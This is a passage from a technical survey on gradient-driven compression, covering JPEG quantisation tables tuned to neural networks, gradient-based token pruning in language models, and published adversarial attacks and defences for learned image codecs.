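Compression could still protect a network indirectly if attacks made on the public, uncompressed version failed on the compressed one. The evidence is mixed. *To Compress or Not to Compress* (2019) tested pruned and quantised networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and found that adversarial examples transferred in both directions. Examples made on the full network were somewhat less effective on compressed ones when the attack was a version of FGSM. Transfer from compressed to full networks matters for companies that sell devices with compressed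 models, because an attacker could buy a security camera, craft examples on its model, and use them against the company's full model and other products.

Bernhard and colleagues found that FGSM and iterated FGSM examples transferred poorly between networks with different bit widths. They attribute this to rounding, which can map the original and altered values to the same number, and to differences in the direction of the networks' gradients. Examples from the Carlini and Wagner attack transferred better when the attacker aimed for a more confident mistake, except to or from fully binary networks. However, in Gupta and Ajanthan's tests, PGD examples made on a full-precision network fooled binary networks more often than PGD examples made directly on the binary networks.

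## Choosing what to discard from an input by its gradient, from 2018

A cheap camera often cannot run a large network, even a compressed one, so it sends its pictures to a server. The wireless link then becomes the bottleneck. *DeepN-JPEG* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2018) cites measurements in which a 152-kilobyte JPEG took 95 milliseconds to upload over Wi-Fi and 870 over 3G, while the network AlexNet needed only 6 to 82 milliseconds to classify it. Often only the network uses the picture, so input gradients can determine what the camera leaves out.

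### A JPEG table for networks

JPEG's usual quantisation tables suit human eyes, but networks may depend on the fine patterns that these tables round most coarsely. Liu and colleagues trained AlexNet on ImageNet photographs at JPEG quality 100 and tested it on more strongly compressed copies. At quality 20 the files were about five times smaller, but accuracy dropped by about 9 percentage points, roughly as much as the deeper network GoogLeNet had gained over AlexNet. Removing the six finest patterns from one photograph of a junco led to the label "robin", although the altered photograph looks almost identical to a person.

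To fix this, they first measure how much each of the 64 DCT coefficients varies across sample images from every class. Coefficients that vary a lot get quantization steps as small as 5, and those that hardly vary get steps of up to 255. The resulting files were about 3.5 times smaller than at quality 100, with about the same accuracy for AlexNet and four other networks. Quality 100 barely compresses an image, so the saving over the settings people normally use would be smaller.

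This table uses no gradients. It rests on the assumption that a coefficient matters to the network if it varies across images, which need not be true. The fourth value of the running example could vary widely between inputs without affecting the classifier.

### GRACE: a table from gradients

In 2019 Xiufeng Xie and Kyu-Han Kim replaced the statistics with a direct measurement of the network's sensitivity. Hewlett Packard's *Image compression with bounded deep neural network perception loss*, a patent on which they are the inventors, describes their method, GRACE (gradient-driven compression for edge). It works as follows:

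1. Run about 15 probe images through the network and backpropagate the loss to the pixels.
2. Continue the backward pass through the inverse DCT to get the gradient for each coefficient sₙ. By the chain rule, this is ∂L/∂sₙ = Σᵢ (∂L/∂xᵢ)(∂xᵢ/∂sₙ), summed over the pixels xᵢ.
3. Average the size of the gradient for each coefficient over the probe images. Call the result |gₙ|.
4. Choose a limit B on the total rise in loss.
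5. Divide B equally among the N coefficients.
6. Check whether any coefficient has a larger share than it can use, because even rounding it to zero would raise the loss by less. Reduce its share to what it can use and divide the rest equally among the others. Repeat until no share is too large.
7. Set each coefficient's step to twice its share divided by |gₙ|.

The camera then uses these steps in an ordinary JPEG encoder. Compressing an image takes no longer than before, and any standard decoder can read the result because a JPEG file contains its own quantisation table. The limit B serves as JPEG's quality setting, since a larger B gives smaller files and lower accuracy.

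The average in the third step has to ignore the gradients' signs. Ye (2025), in *JPEG Compliant Compression for Both Human and Machine, A Report*, tested whether each coefficient's gradient averages to zero across images, and could reject this for only two coefficients. In a signed average, positive and negative gradients would therefore nearly cancel, and the network would appear insensitive to the coefficients.

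### Why equal shares give the smallest file

To first order, rounding a coefficient with step qₙ raises the loss by at most

dₙ = |gₙ|qₙ/2.

The file stores the coefficient as a whole number of about |sₙ|/qₙ, which takes about log₂(|sₙ|/qₙ) bits. Doubling the step halves this number and saves one bit. Since qₙ = 2dₙ/|gₙ|, the total is

bits ≈ Σ log₂(|sₙ||gₙ|/2) − log₂(d₁d₂…d_N).

The first term does not depend on the steps, so the smallest file is the one with the largest product d₁d₂…d_N. The limit on the loss requires that the dₙ add up to at most B. By the inequality of arithmetic and geometric means,

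(d₁d₂…d_N)^(1/N) ≤ (d₁ + d₂ + … + d_N)/N ≤ B/N,

and both sides are equal only if every dₙ is B/N. The best steps are therefore

qₙ = 2B/(N|gₙ|).

A coefficient with half the gradient gets twice the step, so every coefficient can do the same amount of harm.

The logarithm only approximates JPEG's file size. In 2022, Xie, Zhou and colleagues counted the bits needed before JPEG's final lossless coding more carefully in *Bandwidth-Aware Adaptive Codec for DNN Inference Offloading in IoT*. A coefficient that rounds to a non-zero value needs 1 + ⌊log₂(|sₙ|/qₙ + 0.5)⌋ bits for the value, where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down, and nine more for its sign, its length and the number of zeros next to it. A coefficient that rounds to zero needs none. Pushing a coefficient to zero therefore saves considerably more bits than the logarithm implies, and equal shares are not exactly optimal.

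### The running example compressed

Suppose the four inputs of the running example are DCT coefficients and the limit is B = 0.04. Each coefficient starts with a share of 0.01. The fourth has a gradient of zero and cannot use its share, so that share is split equally among the other three, which raises each of their shares to 0.0133.

| | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.9 |
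| Size of gradient | 0.538 | 0.269 | 0.134 | 0 |
| Share of B | 0.0133 | 0.0133 | 0.0133 | 0 |
| Step | 0.050 | 0.099 | 0.198 | dropped |
| Number stored | 10 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Value restored | 0.496 | 0.198 | 0.397 | 0 |

The logit falls from 1.0 to about 0.992 and the loss rises by only 0.002, because all three rounding errors happen to be small and the effects of two of them cancel. In the worst case, with every value half a step off in the harmful direction, the loss would rise by 0.042, slightly more than the limit B, because B holds only to first order.

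A single step for all four values would be 0.085 under the same first-order limit. It would take about 9.4 bits by the logarithmic formula, compared with 5.4 for GRACE's steps. Most of the saving comes from dropping the fourth value, the largest of the four.

### What GRACE saves

The inventors claim that GRACE produces files 23% smaller than JPEG at similar accuracy for semantic segmentation, which labels every pixel with the kind of object it belongs to. For classification, they claim 90% less bandwidth at the same accuracy. Hewlett Packard also describes the accuracy as guaranteed, which is too strong because the limit applies to a first-order estimate of the loss, based on average gradients from a few images, and even a small rise in loss can change a label.

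An outside test supports the segmentation figure. Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *DNN-Driven Compressive Offloading for Edge-Assisted Semantic Video Segmentation*, compared GRACE with JPEG, the video codec H.264 and their own method, STAC, on street scenes filmed from a car. They adjusted each method to about the same accuracy, measured by the overlap between predicted and true regions.

| Method | Kilobits per second | Accuracy | Frames sent per second |
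|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG, quality 96 | 29,260 | 65.94% | 6.8 |
| H.264 | 25,670 | 66.22% | 17 |
| GRACE | 23,120 | 66.04% | 6.8 |
| STAC | 19,450 | 66.16% | 6.8 |

GRACE needed 21% fewer bits than JPEG, close to the 23% that its inventors claim. The comparison with H.264 is less direct because H.264 sent every frame. The other methods sent only some frames, and the device estimated the labels for the skipped frames by tracking how pixels moved.

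### Different steps for different regions

GRACE applies one table to the whole image, but the network may depend on some regions more than others. In principle, the formula for qₙ could give every coefficient of every block its own step. Xiao and colleagues calculate that a frame of 2048 by 1024 pixels would then need about 6 million steps. These would take up 6 megabytes, about as much as the uncompressed frame.

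STAC reduces this to one choice per region. The server prepares 16 tables in advance, all based on GRACE's average gradients but with different limits B. It then computes the gradient for an actual frame, divides the frame into regions of 3 by 3 blocks, and gives each region an equal share of the total limit. For each region, it picks the table whose worst-case rise in loss is closest to that share. Only the table numbers have to be sent over the link. By the time they arrive, the camera is capturing later frames, so STAC shifts the choices to follow the moving pixels and applies them to those frames.

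Regional tables used up to 21% fewer bits than GRACE on one network, 13% fewer on another and 12% fewer on a second dataset. The researchers also tried giving more bits to the edges of objects, where segmentation errors tend to matter, but this did worse than ordinary JPEG at a similar file size. Their gradient maps showed that the most sensitive regions were often elsewhere.

When the network is confident, the loss gradient can lead GRACE and STAC to discard values that matter. If we multiply the running example's weights by 10, the loss gradient almost vanishes. By the first-order estimate, rounding all four values to zero would then raise the loss by only 0.0006, well within the limit of 0.04, so GRACE would discard the entire input. But the logit would fall from 10 to 0, and the classifier's output would be no better than a guess. Averaging over probe images reduces this danger, because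 the network is less certain about some of them.

STAC uses the gradient of a single frame, without such an average. Xiao and colleagues found that the gradient on a nearly uncompressed frame, computed with the correct labels, poorly predicted how fast the loss rose under compression. They instead take the gradient on the compressed frame and treat the network's own predictions as the correct labels. This gradient followed the actual rise more closely. It also suits real use, because live video comes without correct labels.

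### Measuring error with the Jacobian

Another way to avoid the problem of confident predictions is to protect the network's internal features instead of its loss. Fernández-Menduiña, Pavez and Ortega (2024), in *Feature-Preserving Rate-Distortion Optimization in Image Coding for Machines*, did this without changing the quantisation table. A video encoder can code each block in several ways, and normally picks the one that minimises

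squared pixel error + λ × number of bits.

They replaced the pixel error with an estimate of how far the compression moves the features, the values that one of the network's layers passes on. If f(x) is the vector of features and J its Jacobian, then to first order

‖f(x̂) − f(x)‖₂² ≈ ‖J(x̂ − x)‖₂²,

where x̂ is the compressed image. An error counts heavily if it lies in a direction in which the features change quickly, and not at all if the features ignore it.

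This measure also accounts for errors that cancel. Suppose compression raises the first value of the running example by 0.05 and the second by 0.1. If the logit is the only feature, J is (2, −1, 0.5, 0) and the two effects add up to 2(0.05) − 0.1 = 0, so the estimated error is zero. GRACE's worst-case sum counts both errors in full and gives a rise in loss of 0.054. GRACE needs the worst case because it fixes the steps before it receives the image, while the encoder here can use the actual errors when it compares its options.

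Fernández-Menduiña and colleagues found two drawbacks to evaluating the true feature distance for every option instead of approximating it. Each option requires a pass through the network, and the distance sometimes rises when the encoder uses more bits, which makes the trade-off erratic. The approximation is a quadratic function of the error and behaves more regularly. However, it requires small errors, and it leaves out interactions between errors in different blocks so that the encoder can treat each block separately.

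The researchers avoid one backward pass per feature by forming a few random combinations of the features, two to eight in their tests, and differentiating only those. By the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, enough random combinations approximately preserve distances. Varga and colleagues had used a similar shortcut for the Jacobian penalty.

They tested the method with the H.264 codec on 200 everyday photographs from the COCO collection and 50 pictures of pedestrians. The table gives the average reduction in bits at equal accuracy, compared with an encoder that minimises squared pixel error.

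| Error measure | COCO, outlining objects | COCO, detecting objects | Outlining pedestrians | Detecting pedestrians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True feature distance | 5.6% | 5.8% | 4.3% | 5.0% |
| Jacobian, 2 backward passes | 6.0% | 6.3% | not reported | not reported |
| Jacobian, 8 backward passes | 7.8% | 8.3% | 9.1% | 10.0% |

Encoding an image's brightness channel took 7% longer than normal with the Jacobian and 71% longer with the true distance. The savings are modest, but the encoder only chose between two block sizes and changed nothing else. The pedestrian result is more useful in practice because the network's later layers had been retrained for that task while the feature layers stayed fixed, so one measure can serve several tasks that share the same features. The comparison with the true distance may be unfair, because its designers used blocks of 128 by 128 pixels and this test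 used blocks of 16 by 16.

### Images for people and networks

Some images need to work for both a network and a person, as when a guard reviews what a surveillance system has flagged. Ye combined the two aims in one error measure for JPEG. The sensitivity Sᵢ of DCT frequency i is the sum of the squared loss gradients for that frequency over all blocks, averaged over sample images. If eᵢ is the rounding error at that frequency, the measure is

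Σᵢ (1 + λSᵢ)eᵢ².

With λ = 0 this is the ordinary squared error, which reflects what people see, and a larger λ gives more weight to the network. The squares come from a bound on the rise in the loss. To first order, the rise is at most the sum of |gradient| × |error| over all coefficients. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, its square is at most 64 times the sum of sensitivity times squared error over the 64 frequencies.

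If the encoder only had to choose the steps, and only the effect on the network mattered, the argument from equal shares would apply here too. Sᵢqᵢ² would be the same for every frequency, so each step would be inversely proportional to √Sᵢ. GRACE instead makes each step inversely proportional to the average size of the gradient. The two rules differ mainly in how they average, because averaging squares gives more weight to the occasional image with a very large gradient.

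Ye also put the measure into an existing algorithm that adjusts the quantisation table, the rounded values and the lossless coding together for each image. The output is still an ordinary JPEG file. Networks usually shrink an image before processing it, which changes the sensitivities, so Ye derived a formula that converts sensitivities measured at one resolution to those at another. Ye measured the sensitivities on 10,000 ImageNet training images.

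With AlexNet, the method matched default JPEG's accuracy with 9.6 times fewer bits. Ye describes this as equivalent to a gain of 0.81 percentage points at 0.61 bits per pixel. The accuracy gain is the more informative figure because extra bits hardly raise accuracy once an image is good enough for the network, so JPEG needs many of them to close a gap of less than one point.

The gradients seem to cause the gain. When Ye set λ to 0 and left the rest of the algorithm unchanged, accuracy was usually worse than with default JPEG. The algorithm's images also usually looked better to people. At one setting for the network VGG-16, their signal-to-noise ratio was 2.1 decibels higher than default JPEG's at the same file size.

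### Where the first-order estimate fails

The first-order estimate can fail badly at the large steps that strong compression needs. In the earlier variant of the running example, a hidden unit subtracts 10 · max(0, 0.45 − x₁) from the logit but does not affect the gradient at x₁ = 0.5. With a limit of B = 0.2, GRACE drops the last three values and gives the first a step of 0.344, which rounds it from 0.5 to 0.344. The rounding activates the unit, the logit falls to −0.38 and the label flips. The loss rises by 0.59, about three times the limit.

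Zheng and colleagues found the same weakness in practice. They tested OptS, a sensitivity method that some of them had developed earlier, on ImageNet with the small network MobileNetV2. OptS did about as well as their new method, J4D, at high bit rates but much worse at low ones. Near 1 bit per pixel, OptS was worse than default JPEG.

J4D, published in June 2026, avoids the estimate by training the quantisation table itself. The network's weights stay fixed, and gradient descent adjusts the steps to minimise

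loss on the compressed image + λ × estimated bits per pixel.

Each training step compresses real images with the current table and measures the actual loss, so the gradient only has to predict the effect of a small change to the table, not that of the whole compression.

Both terms need a smooth stand-in for rounding. J4D uses a quantiser that rounds at random. A coefficient C becomes the multiple kq of the step q with a probability proportional to

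exp(−α(C − kq)²),

so nearby multiples are more likely. For training, J4D replaces the random result with its average, which varies smoothly with both C and q. With a step of 10 and α = 0.05, a coefficient of 37 becomes 40 with probability 88% and 30 with probability 12%, so the average is 38.8. As α grows, the average approaches the ordinary rounded value of 40. Zheng and colleagues use α = 100, which makes the quantiser almost identical to ordinary rounding.

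The same probabilities give an estimate of the file size. Averaging them over all blocks shows how often each rounded value will occur at a given frequency. The Shannon entropy of this distribution is close to the number of bits per coefficient that JPEG's lossless coding will use. JPEG stores the blocks' average levels as differences, so J4D uses the distribution of those differences for them.

Xie and colleagues had already trained JPEG tables in 2022 with AutoJPEG, using cruder approximations of rounding and file size. AutoJPEG also retrains the network and the colour conversion, and stops only when the images fit a given bandwidth. Zheng and colleagues rebuilt it to train only the tables, and this version did worse than default JPEG at low bit rates for most networks. Their result does not show how well the complete system works.

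### Results for trained tables

The table compares J4D with default JPEG on photographs of 200 bird species, on ImageNet, and on the Pascal VOC segmentation dataset. The middle columns give each method's accuracy at nearly the same low bit rate. The last column gives the bits per pixel each method needs to match the accuracy of very high-quality JPEG.

| Network and data | Bits per pixel | Accuracy, JPEG | Accuracy, J4D | Bits per pixel at equal accuracy, JPEG and J4D |
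|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, birds | 0.22 | 34.9% | 46.0% | 8.74 and 1.74 |
| MobileNetV2, birds | 0.25 | 40.9% | 52.5% | 8.74 and 2.62 |
| MobileNetV2, ImageNet | 2.0 | 69.5% | 70.4% | 10.10 and 5.15 |
| Swin-T, ImageNet | 2.0 | 75.6% | 77.8% | 10.10 and 5.04 |
| DeepLabv3-MobileNet, Pascal VOC | 0.26 | 39.9% | 46.2% | 7.55 and 1.58 |

The two headline figures, 80.05% fewer bits and 11.60 points more accuracy, come from opposite extremes of bit rate. The first compares J4D with JPEG at 8.74 bits per pixel, more than a third of the 24 bits of an uncompressed colour image and a rate few people would choose to save space. The second applies at 0.25 bits per pixel, where compression lowers MobileNetV2's accuracy by more than ten points even with J4D. Between these extremes, at 2 bits per pixel on ImageNet, J4D gains 0.8 to 2.2 points. The published curves also use the best of many training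 runs with different starting tables and values of λ, which probably makes J4D look slightly better than it is.

The learned tables generally have smaller steps than JPEG's for fine patterns and larger ones for coarse patterns, as Liu and colleagues' experiments suggest they should. A table trained for one network usually beat default JPEG on another, and a single table trained on three networks together did about as well as three separate tables. This matters for a camera whose owner may later change the network on the server.

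Training a table for ImageNet took 20 passes through the training data on four graphics processors, while GRACE needs the gradients of about 15 images. The simpler methods do about as well when compression is light, so J4D seems worth the extra computation mainly when compression is strong. J4D also still uses input gradients at high bit rates, where Zheng and colleagues start training from a table based on sensitivities.

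### Dropping words from a prompt

Language models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Every token interacts with every other, so lengthening the prompt from 4,000 to 128,000 tokens multiplies the computation by 122 for Mistral-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters. *Saliency-driven Dynamic Token Pruning for Large Language Models* (Tao, Tang and colleagues, 2025) uses gradients to choose which tokens the model can drop while processing the prompt.

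Each layer of the model represents a token as a vector of numbers. Tao's team score a token by multiplying this vector by the gradient of the model's output with respect to the vector. To first order, this is how much the output would change if the vector became zero. On Llama 2, only a few tokens had high scores, and deeper layers had fewer of them. Tokens that scored low in an early layer usually scored low later too, so the model can drop them permanently.

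Computing these gradients for every new prompt would defeat the purpose, since it requires a full forward and backward pass. The researchers therefore compute them only during training, and train small two-layer networks to predict the scores from the token vectors. The training loss penalises errors in both the scores and their order, because the order determines which tokens stay. The language model does not change. Ten of these predictors sit between its layers, and each keeps 90% of the remaining tokens, so about 35% (0.9¹⁰) are left at the end. The first four tokens and the most recent 10% always stay.

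On eight short tasks, average accuracy hardly changed:

| Model | All tokens | 65% dropped |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 58.62% | 59.88% |
| Mistral-7B | 71.39% | 71.24% |
| BLOOM-7B | 54.03% | 53.90% |

Scores fell more on long documents. On LongBench, a collection of tasks with long texts, Mistral-7B's average score fell from 42.34 to 39.82. LLMLingua-2, which uses a separate model to shorten the prompt before the main model reads it, scored 35.16 at the same compression. With 128,000 tokens, the method made Mistral-7B 1.75 times faster and cut its memory use by 34%. With 4,000 tokens, the model was only 1.08 times faster, because most of the time then goes into writing the answer.

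Despite the method's name, most of this performance comes from training the predictors, and the gradients add only a small improvement. Tao and colleagues also trained the predictors without the gradient scores, so that they learned only from how dropping tokens changed the model's answers. On four of the short tasks with Llama 2, average accuracy was 65.93% without the scores and 66.82% with them. On LongBench the scores added between 0.01 and 1.12 points, depending on the type of task.

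### Shortening a model's reasoning

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and these steps can be much longer than the answer. Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) use gradients to shorten these steps in *Every Token Leaves a Ripple in the Stream of Thought*. Their method, MIST, deletes the least important tokens from a model's own correct solutions, then fine-tunes the model on the shortened versions so that it learns to write less.

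MIST combines two first-order estimates of a token's importance. The first estimates how much the log-probability of the correct answer would fall if the token's internal vector were set to zero. It is the product of the gradient and the vector, like the score of Tao and colleagues. The second estimates how much that log-probability would rise if the model started with no reasoning and received only this token's vector. Measuring either effect exactly would take a separate run for every token, but the estimates need only two backward passes for a whole solution.

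The results suggest that gradient size alone is a poor guide to what to discard. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, MIST shortened the output of the 7-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5 by 21.3% and lowered accuracy by 2.4%. A score based only on gradient size shortened the output by 8.9% and lowered accuracy by 11.9%. As with pruned weights, a large gradient matters little if the token's vector is already close to zero. The comparison is imperfect because the gradient-only score uses one layer and MIST uses them all. But when Zhao and colleagues restricted MIST to one layer, it lost at most 4.6 points in a test on harder mathematics problems.

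Both of MIST's estimates apply to one token at a time. If a number appears twice in a solution, the model may do well with one copy removed but not with both removed, and a first-order score cannot show this.

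## Attacks on codecs and the security of gradient-based quantisation, from 2022

JPEG applies fixed formulas, and only its quantisation tables can be tuned. A learned codec replaces most of these formulas with neural networks. *End-to-End Learned Image Coding* (Lu, Shi and Ma, 2026) describes the usual design. An encoder network turns an image x into a grid of numbers y = gₐ(x), called latents, which are rounded to ŷ. An entropy model predicts how probable each rounded value is, so that a lossless coder can give probable values short codes. A decoder network rebuilds the image as gₛ(ŷ). Training minimises R + λD, where R is the expected number of bits and D is the difference between the rebuilt image and the original. On many benchmarks these codecs beat H.266, the successor to H.264 and H.265, and standards bodies have begun to adopt them, for example in JPEG AI.

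To train such a codec, engineers need gradients of R and D through the whole chain, so they use a differentiable stand-in for rounding. An attacker can continue the same backward pass to the pixels. This allows two attacks, both with a limit ε on the size of the change δ:

- A rate attack maximises the estimated number of bits, R(x + δ) = −log₂ p(ŷ′), where ŷ′ are the rounded latents of the altered image. Many codecs also send side information to help the entropy model, and its bits count too.
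- A distortion attack maximises ‖x − gₛ(Q(gₐ(x + δ)))‖₂², the squared difference between the original and the rebuilt image, where Q is the rounding.

Neither attack needs a label, since the original image serves as the reference. White-box access is also more realistic for codecs than for most classifiers. In *Reconstruction Distortion of Learned Image Compression with Imperceptible Perturbations*, Sui, Li and colleagues (2023) assume that the attacker knows the codec completely, because codecs are usually standardised so that files work everywhere.

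### Inflating the file

Liu, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *MALICE*, introduced the rate attack. They took up to 600 small steps along the sign of the gradient and kept the total change within an L2 norm of 30, or about 7 grey levels out of 255 per pixel value on average. They attacked six codec designs at six quality settings, using the 24 photographs in the Kodak test set. The table shows how many times larger the files became for four of the designs. For the black-box attack, they generated the altered images with a simple imitation of JPEG that had a trained entropy model.

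| Codec | What the entropy model uses | White-box, lowest quality | White-box, highest quality | Black-box, highest quality | Random noise, highest quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| factor | fixed distributions | 1.6 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 1.1 |
| hyperPri | side information | 4.7 | 21.0 | 1.9 | 1.4 |
| hyperCm | side information and earlier latents | 56.3 | 17.1 | 1.9 | 1.4 |
| residAtn | as hyperCm, with attention layers in the codec | 2.8 | 8.6 | 1.8 | 1.2 |

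In the worst case, the average file size of the Kodak photographs grew from about 5.5 to 306 kilobytes. One codec needed 21.7 bits per pixel for the attacked images, almost as many as the 24 bits of an uncompressed image. An attacker who can submit many such images could fill a device's storage or saturate its network connection. A service that plans its capacity around average file sizes would be especially vulnerable.

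Codecs with more accurate entropy models were generally more vulnerable. Kang Liu and colleagues suggest that the attack works better when the estimate it follows is more accurate. Another likely reason is that values far from a confident prediction take many more bits to encode. If the entropy model predicts a latent with a Gaussian distribution, a value five standard deviations from the prediction takes about 18 more bits than one that matches it.

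They also propose attention layers as a defence, but their results only partly support this. Attention helped the more complex codec, but adding it to the simplest one made files grow slightly more under attack at all six quality settings, although it improved that codec's ordinary compression.

Images from the black-box attack also made ordinary JPEG files up to 1.5 times larger. JPEG has no trained network to exploit, but fine noise takes many bits to encode in any codec.

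### Ruining the picture

Sui and colleagues tested the distortion attack on four codecs with L∞ budgets of 32 and 64 grey levels. They added a term to the loss that steers the change towards high frequencies, which people notice less. With a budget of 32 on the codec they call Joint, the altered photographs had a structural similarity of 0.92 to the originals (1 means identical). After compression and decoding, the similarity was 0.16, and the subject of the picture was practically unrecognisable.

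The changes are probably noticeable, although Sui and colleagues call them almost imperceptible. The signal-to-noise ratio they report for these altered photographs, 21.4 decibels, means a typical change of about 22 grey levels per pixel value. Their budgets are also 32 and 64 grey levels, compared with the 8 common in tests of classifiers.

Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Attack and Defense Analysis of Learned Image Compression*, compared iterated FGSM and PGD at smaller budgets of 7/255 and 0.03 (about 7.7 grey levels), respectively. They attacked six published codecs at a low and a high quality setting.

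| Attack | Aim | Worst result | Codec |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iterated FGSM | more bits | 18.95 times the bits per pixel | Mbt, low quality |
| PGD | more bits | 19.15 times the bits per pixel | Mbt, low quality |
| Iterated FGSM | distortion | signal-to-noise ratio down 30.32% | Anchor, high quality |
| PGD | distortion | signal-to-noise ratio down 61.55% | Anchor, high quality |

The percentages understate the distortion because decibels are logarithmic. A fall of 61.55% from about 35 decibels means the squared error grew roughly 145-fold. The damage is permanent if the owner keeps only the compressed file, as a security camera's owner might. Checking file sizes would not reliably reveal the distortion attack, since it made files from the low-quality codecs smaller.

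Mbt is the same design as hyperCm, for which Kang Liu and colleagues measured a 32-fold increase at the same quality setting. One possible reason for the difference is that their L2 budget let the attack concentrate its changes in a few places.

Zhu and colleagues also passed some of the altered images to H.266. Images designed to ruin the Anchor codec's output lowered H.266's signal-to-noise ratio only from 46 to 43.6 decibels but raised its bit rate from 0.66 to 2.4 bits per pixel. Without a comparison with random noise, it is unclear how much of this increase is specific to the attack.

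*Bitstream Collisions in Neural Image Compression via Adversarial Perturbations* (2025) describes a third kind of attack, which makes two different images compress to the same file. The decoder then returns the same picture for both, and nobody can tell from the file which image was compressed.

### JPEG AI and adversarial training

JPEG AI is the first image compression standard based entirely on neural networks. In *Exploring adversarial robustness of JPEG AI*, Kovalev, Bychkov and colleagues (2024) compared three of its development versions with other learned codecs under six white-box attacks. JPEG AI was relatively robust but still vulnerable, and version 6.1 was more robust than version 5.1. The researchers crafted the attacks on its core network without the standard's additional filters, so attacks designed for the complete codec might do more damage.

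Attacks on one version also worked on others. This matters for a standard because an attacker could prepare images before a manufacturer releases its own version. Attacks aimed only at image quality also increased file sizes. Flipping or shifting the image before compression, and reversing the change afterwards, reduced the damage somewhat. The attacks were not designed to counter these defences, and an attacker could probably weaken them by averaging gradients over many random shifts.

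Adversarial training gives stronger protection but can worsen performance on unaltered images. Zhu and colleagues retrained two codecs on a mixture of original and PGD images. The rate attack then multiplied Mbt's bits per pixel by only 1.44, instead of 19.15, but the combined objective R + λD on unaltered images rose by 34%. For Anchor, retrained against the distortion attack, it rose by 54%. Chen and Ma (2021), in *Towards Robust Neural Image Compression*, had reported that fine-tuning on adversarial examples preserved compression performance, so the effect on unaltered images may depend on the attack and the training procedure.

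### Training codecs with noisy inputs

Zou, Huang and Jiang (2026), in *Noise-Regularized Training for Learned Image Compression*, propose a simpler change to training. They add Gaussian noise to the encoder's input but still train the decoder to reproduce the clean image. This adds essentially no training time, and the finished codec runs as before.

Bishop had shown that small input noise acts as a penalty on a network's derivatives. Zou and colleagues extend the argument to compression. Let f be the whole codec, from input image to rebuilt image, let J be its Jacobian, and let η be noise with standard deviation σ. For small σ, the average distortion is

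average of ‖f(x + η) − x‖₂² ≈ ‖f(x) − x‖₂² + σ²‖J‖_F² + σ²(f(x) − x) · Δf(x).

The second term on the right is a Jacobian penalty. The third multiplies the error in each rebuilt pixel by the curvature Δf, the sum of that pixel's second derivatives with respect to the input. Bishop could drop the corresponding term because the errors average to zero at the minimum. A codec with a limited number of bits cannot reproduce the image exactly, so f(x) − x is not zero and the term remains. It can be positive or negative, and it matters most at low bit rates.

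The noise also affects the number of bits. If the entropy model predicts latent yᵢ with a Gaussian distribution of variance vᵢ, the main addition to R is

(σ²/2) Σ ‖∇ₓyᵢ‖₂² / vᵢ.

This is another gradient penalty, and it is strongest for the latents that the entropy model predicts most precisely. An unexpected change in these latents also adds the most bits, so the penalty targets a weakness that the rate attack exploits. To keep the curvature term from doing lasting harm, the researchers reduce the noise during training and finish on clean images.

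At equal image quality, the method saved an average of 2.60% of the bits for a codec called ELIC, and between 0.85% and 2.38% for three sizes of another codec, DMCI. On the smallest DMCI model, it also reduced the encoder's sensitivity to small input changes by about 12% and the whole codec's by about 8%.

Zou and colleagues measured sensitivity along 64 random directions per image, so their results don't establish robustness to attacks. A photograph has over a million values, and random directions are very unlikely to come close to the worst one. In Kang Liu and colleagues' tests, random noise made files at most 1.4 times larger, while the attack made them up to 56 times larger. Even if the 12% reduction applied in every direction, it would hardly stop an attack of that strength.

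The theory may not fully explain the savings either. It assumes small noise, but an initial standard deviation of 0.125 of the pixel range saved nothing on the smallest DMCI codec, and the best result came from 0.5.

### Do gradient-based tables preserve attacks?

Quantisation tables built from gradients raise a different security problem. GRACE gives the smallest steps to the DCT coefficients with the largest gradients, so it is most precise in storing the coefficients where an attacker can do the most harm.

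The formula for the step size makes this more exact. Rounding can erase a change completely only if the change is smaller than the step. When every coefficient has an equal share of the loss limit B, the step is qₙ = 2B/(N|gₙ|). A change of size δ is therefore larger than the step if

|gₙ|δ > 2B/N.

The left side is the change's first-order effect on the loss. The table can erase changes that would do little harm, but it never completely erases a change whose effect is more than twice the coefficient's share.

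In the running example, the first three inputs each had a share of 0.0133, so the threshold is about 0.0267. The table shows the effect on FGSM with ε = 0.1, where we again treat the inputs as DCT coefficients.

| | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value after FGSM | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| First-order effect on the loss | 0.0538 | 0.0269 | 0.0134 | 0 |
| Step | 0.050 | 0.099 | 0.198 | dropped |
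| Value restored without the attack | 0.496 | 0.198 | 0.397 | 0 |
| Value restored after the attack | 0.397 | 0.297 | 0.397 | 0 |

Quantisation erases the third change, which is the least harmful, and leaves the other two almost unchanged. With quantisation, the attack lowers the logit from about 0.99 to 0.69, compared with a fall from 1.0 to 0.65 without it, so about 85% of the attack's effect remains.

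This is an inference from the formula and a four-input example, and apparently no one has published a test of it on a fixed network with a gradient-based table. Real images could behave differently. GRACE averages its gradients over several images, so the table may use a large step for a coefficient that matters in one image, and erase an attack there. Stronger compression also makes every step larger, which removes more of both the attack and the image.

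An attacker who knows the quantisation table could probably do better than FGSM. Fardin and colleagues optimised their changes through JPEG to move them into the low and middle frequencies, which compression preserves. An attacker may have to choose between frequencies that survive an ordinary table and frequencies that influence the network, but these tend to be the same when the table is gradient-based.

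The closest thing to a direct test suggests the opposite. Salamah, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *JPEG Inspired Deep Learning*, put a trainable JPEG layer in front of a classifier and trained the step sizes and the network together. On CIFAR-100, this improved accuracy under attack by up to 15% for FGSM and 6% for PGD. But the network had adapted to the compression, whereas GRACE leaves the network unchanged. The layer also uses a smoothed form of rounding that can be nearly flat between steps, so gradient masking may explain part of the gain.

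*Protecting JPEG Images Against Adversarial Attacks* (2018) describes a defensive encoder that stores the salient regions of an image precisely and compresses the rest heavily. This removes much of an attack spread over the whole image, but an attacker could concentrate the changes in the salient regions instead.

Quantisation tables designed for defence, such as the one in Liu and colleagues' Feature Distillation, are based on the attack rather than the network's sensitivity. *Countering Adversarial Examples* (2021) divides the 64 frequencies into those where ordinary images vary more and those where adversarial changes vary more. A table that has to save bits, preserve accuracy and resist attacks would have to compromise between this approach and GRACE's.

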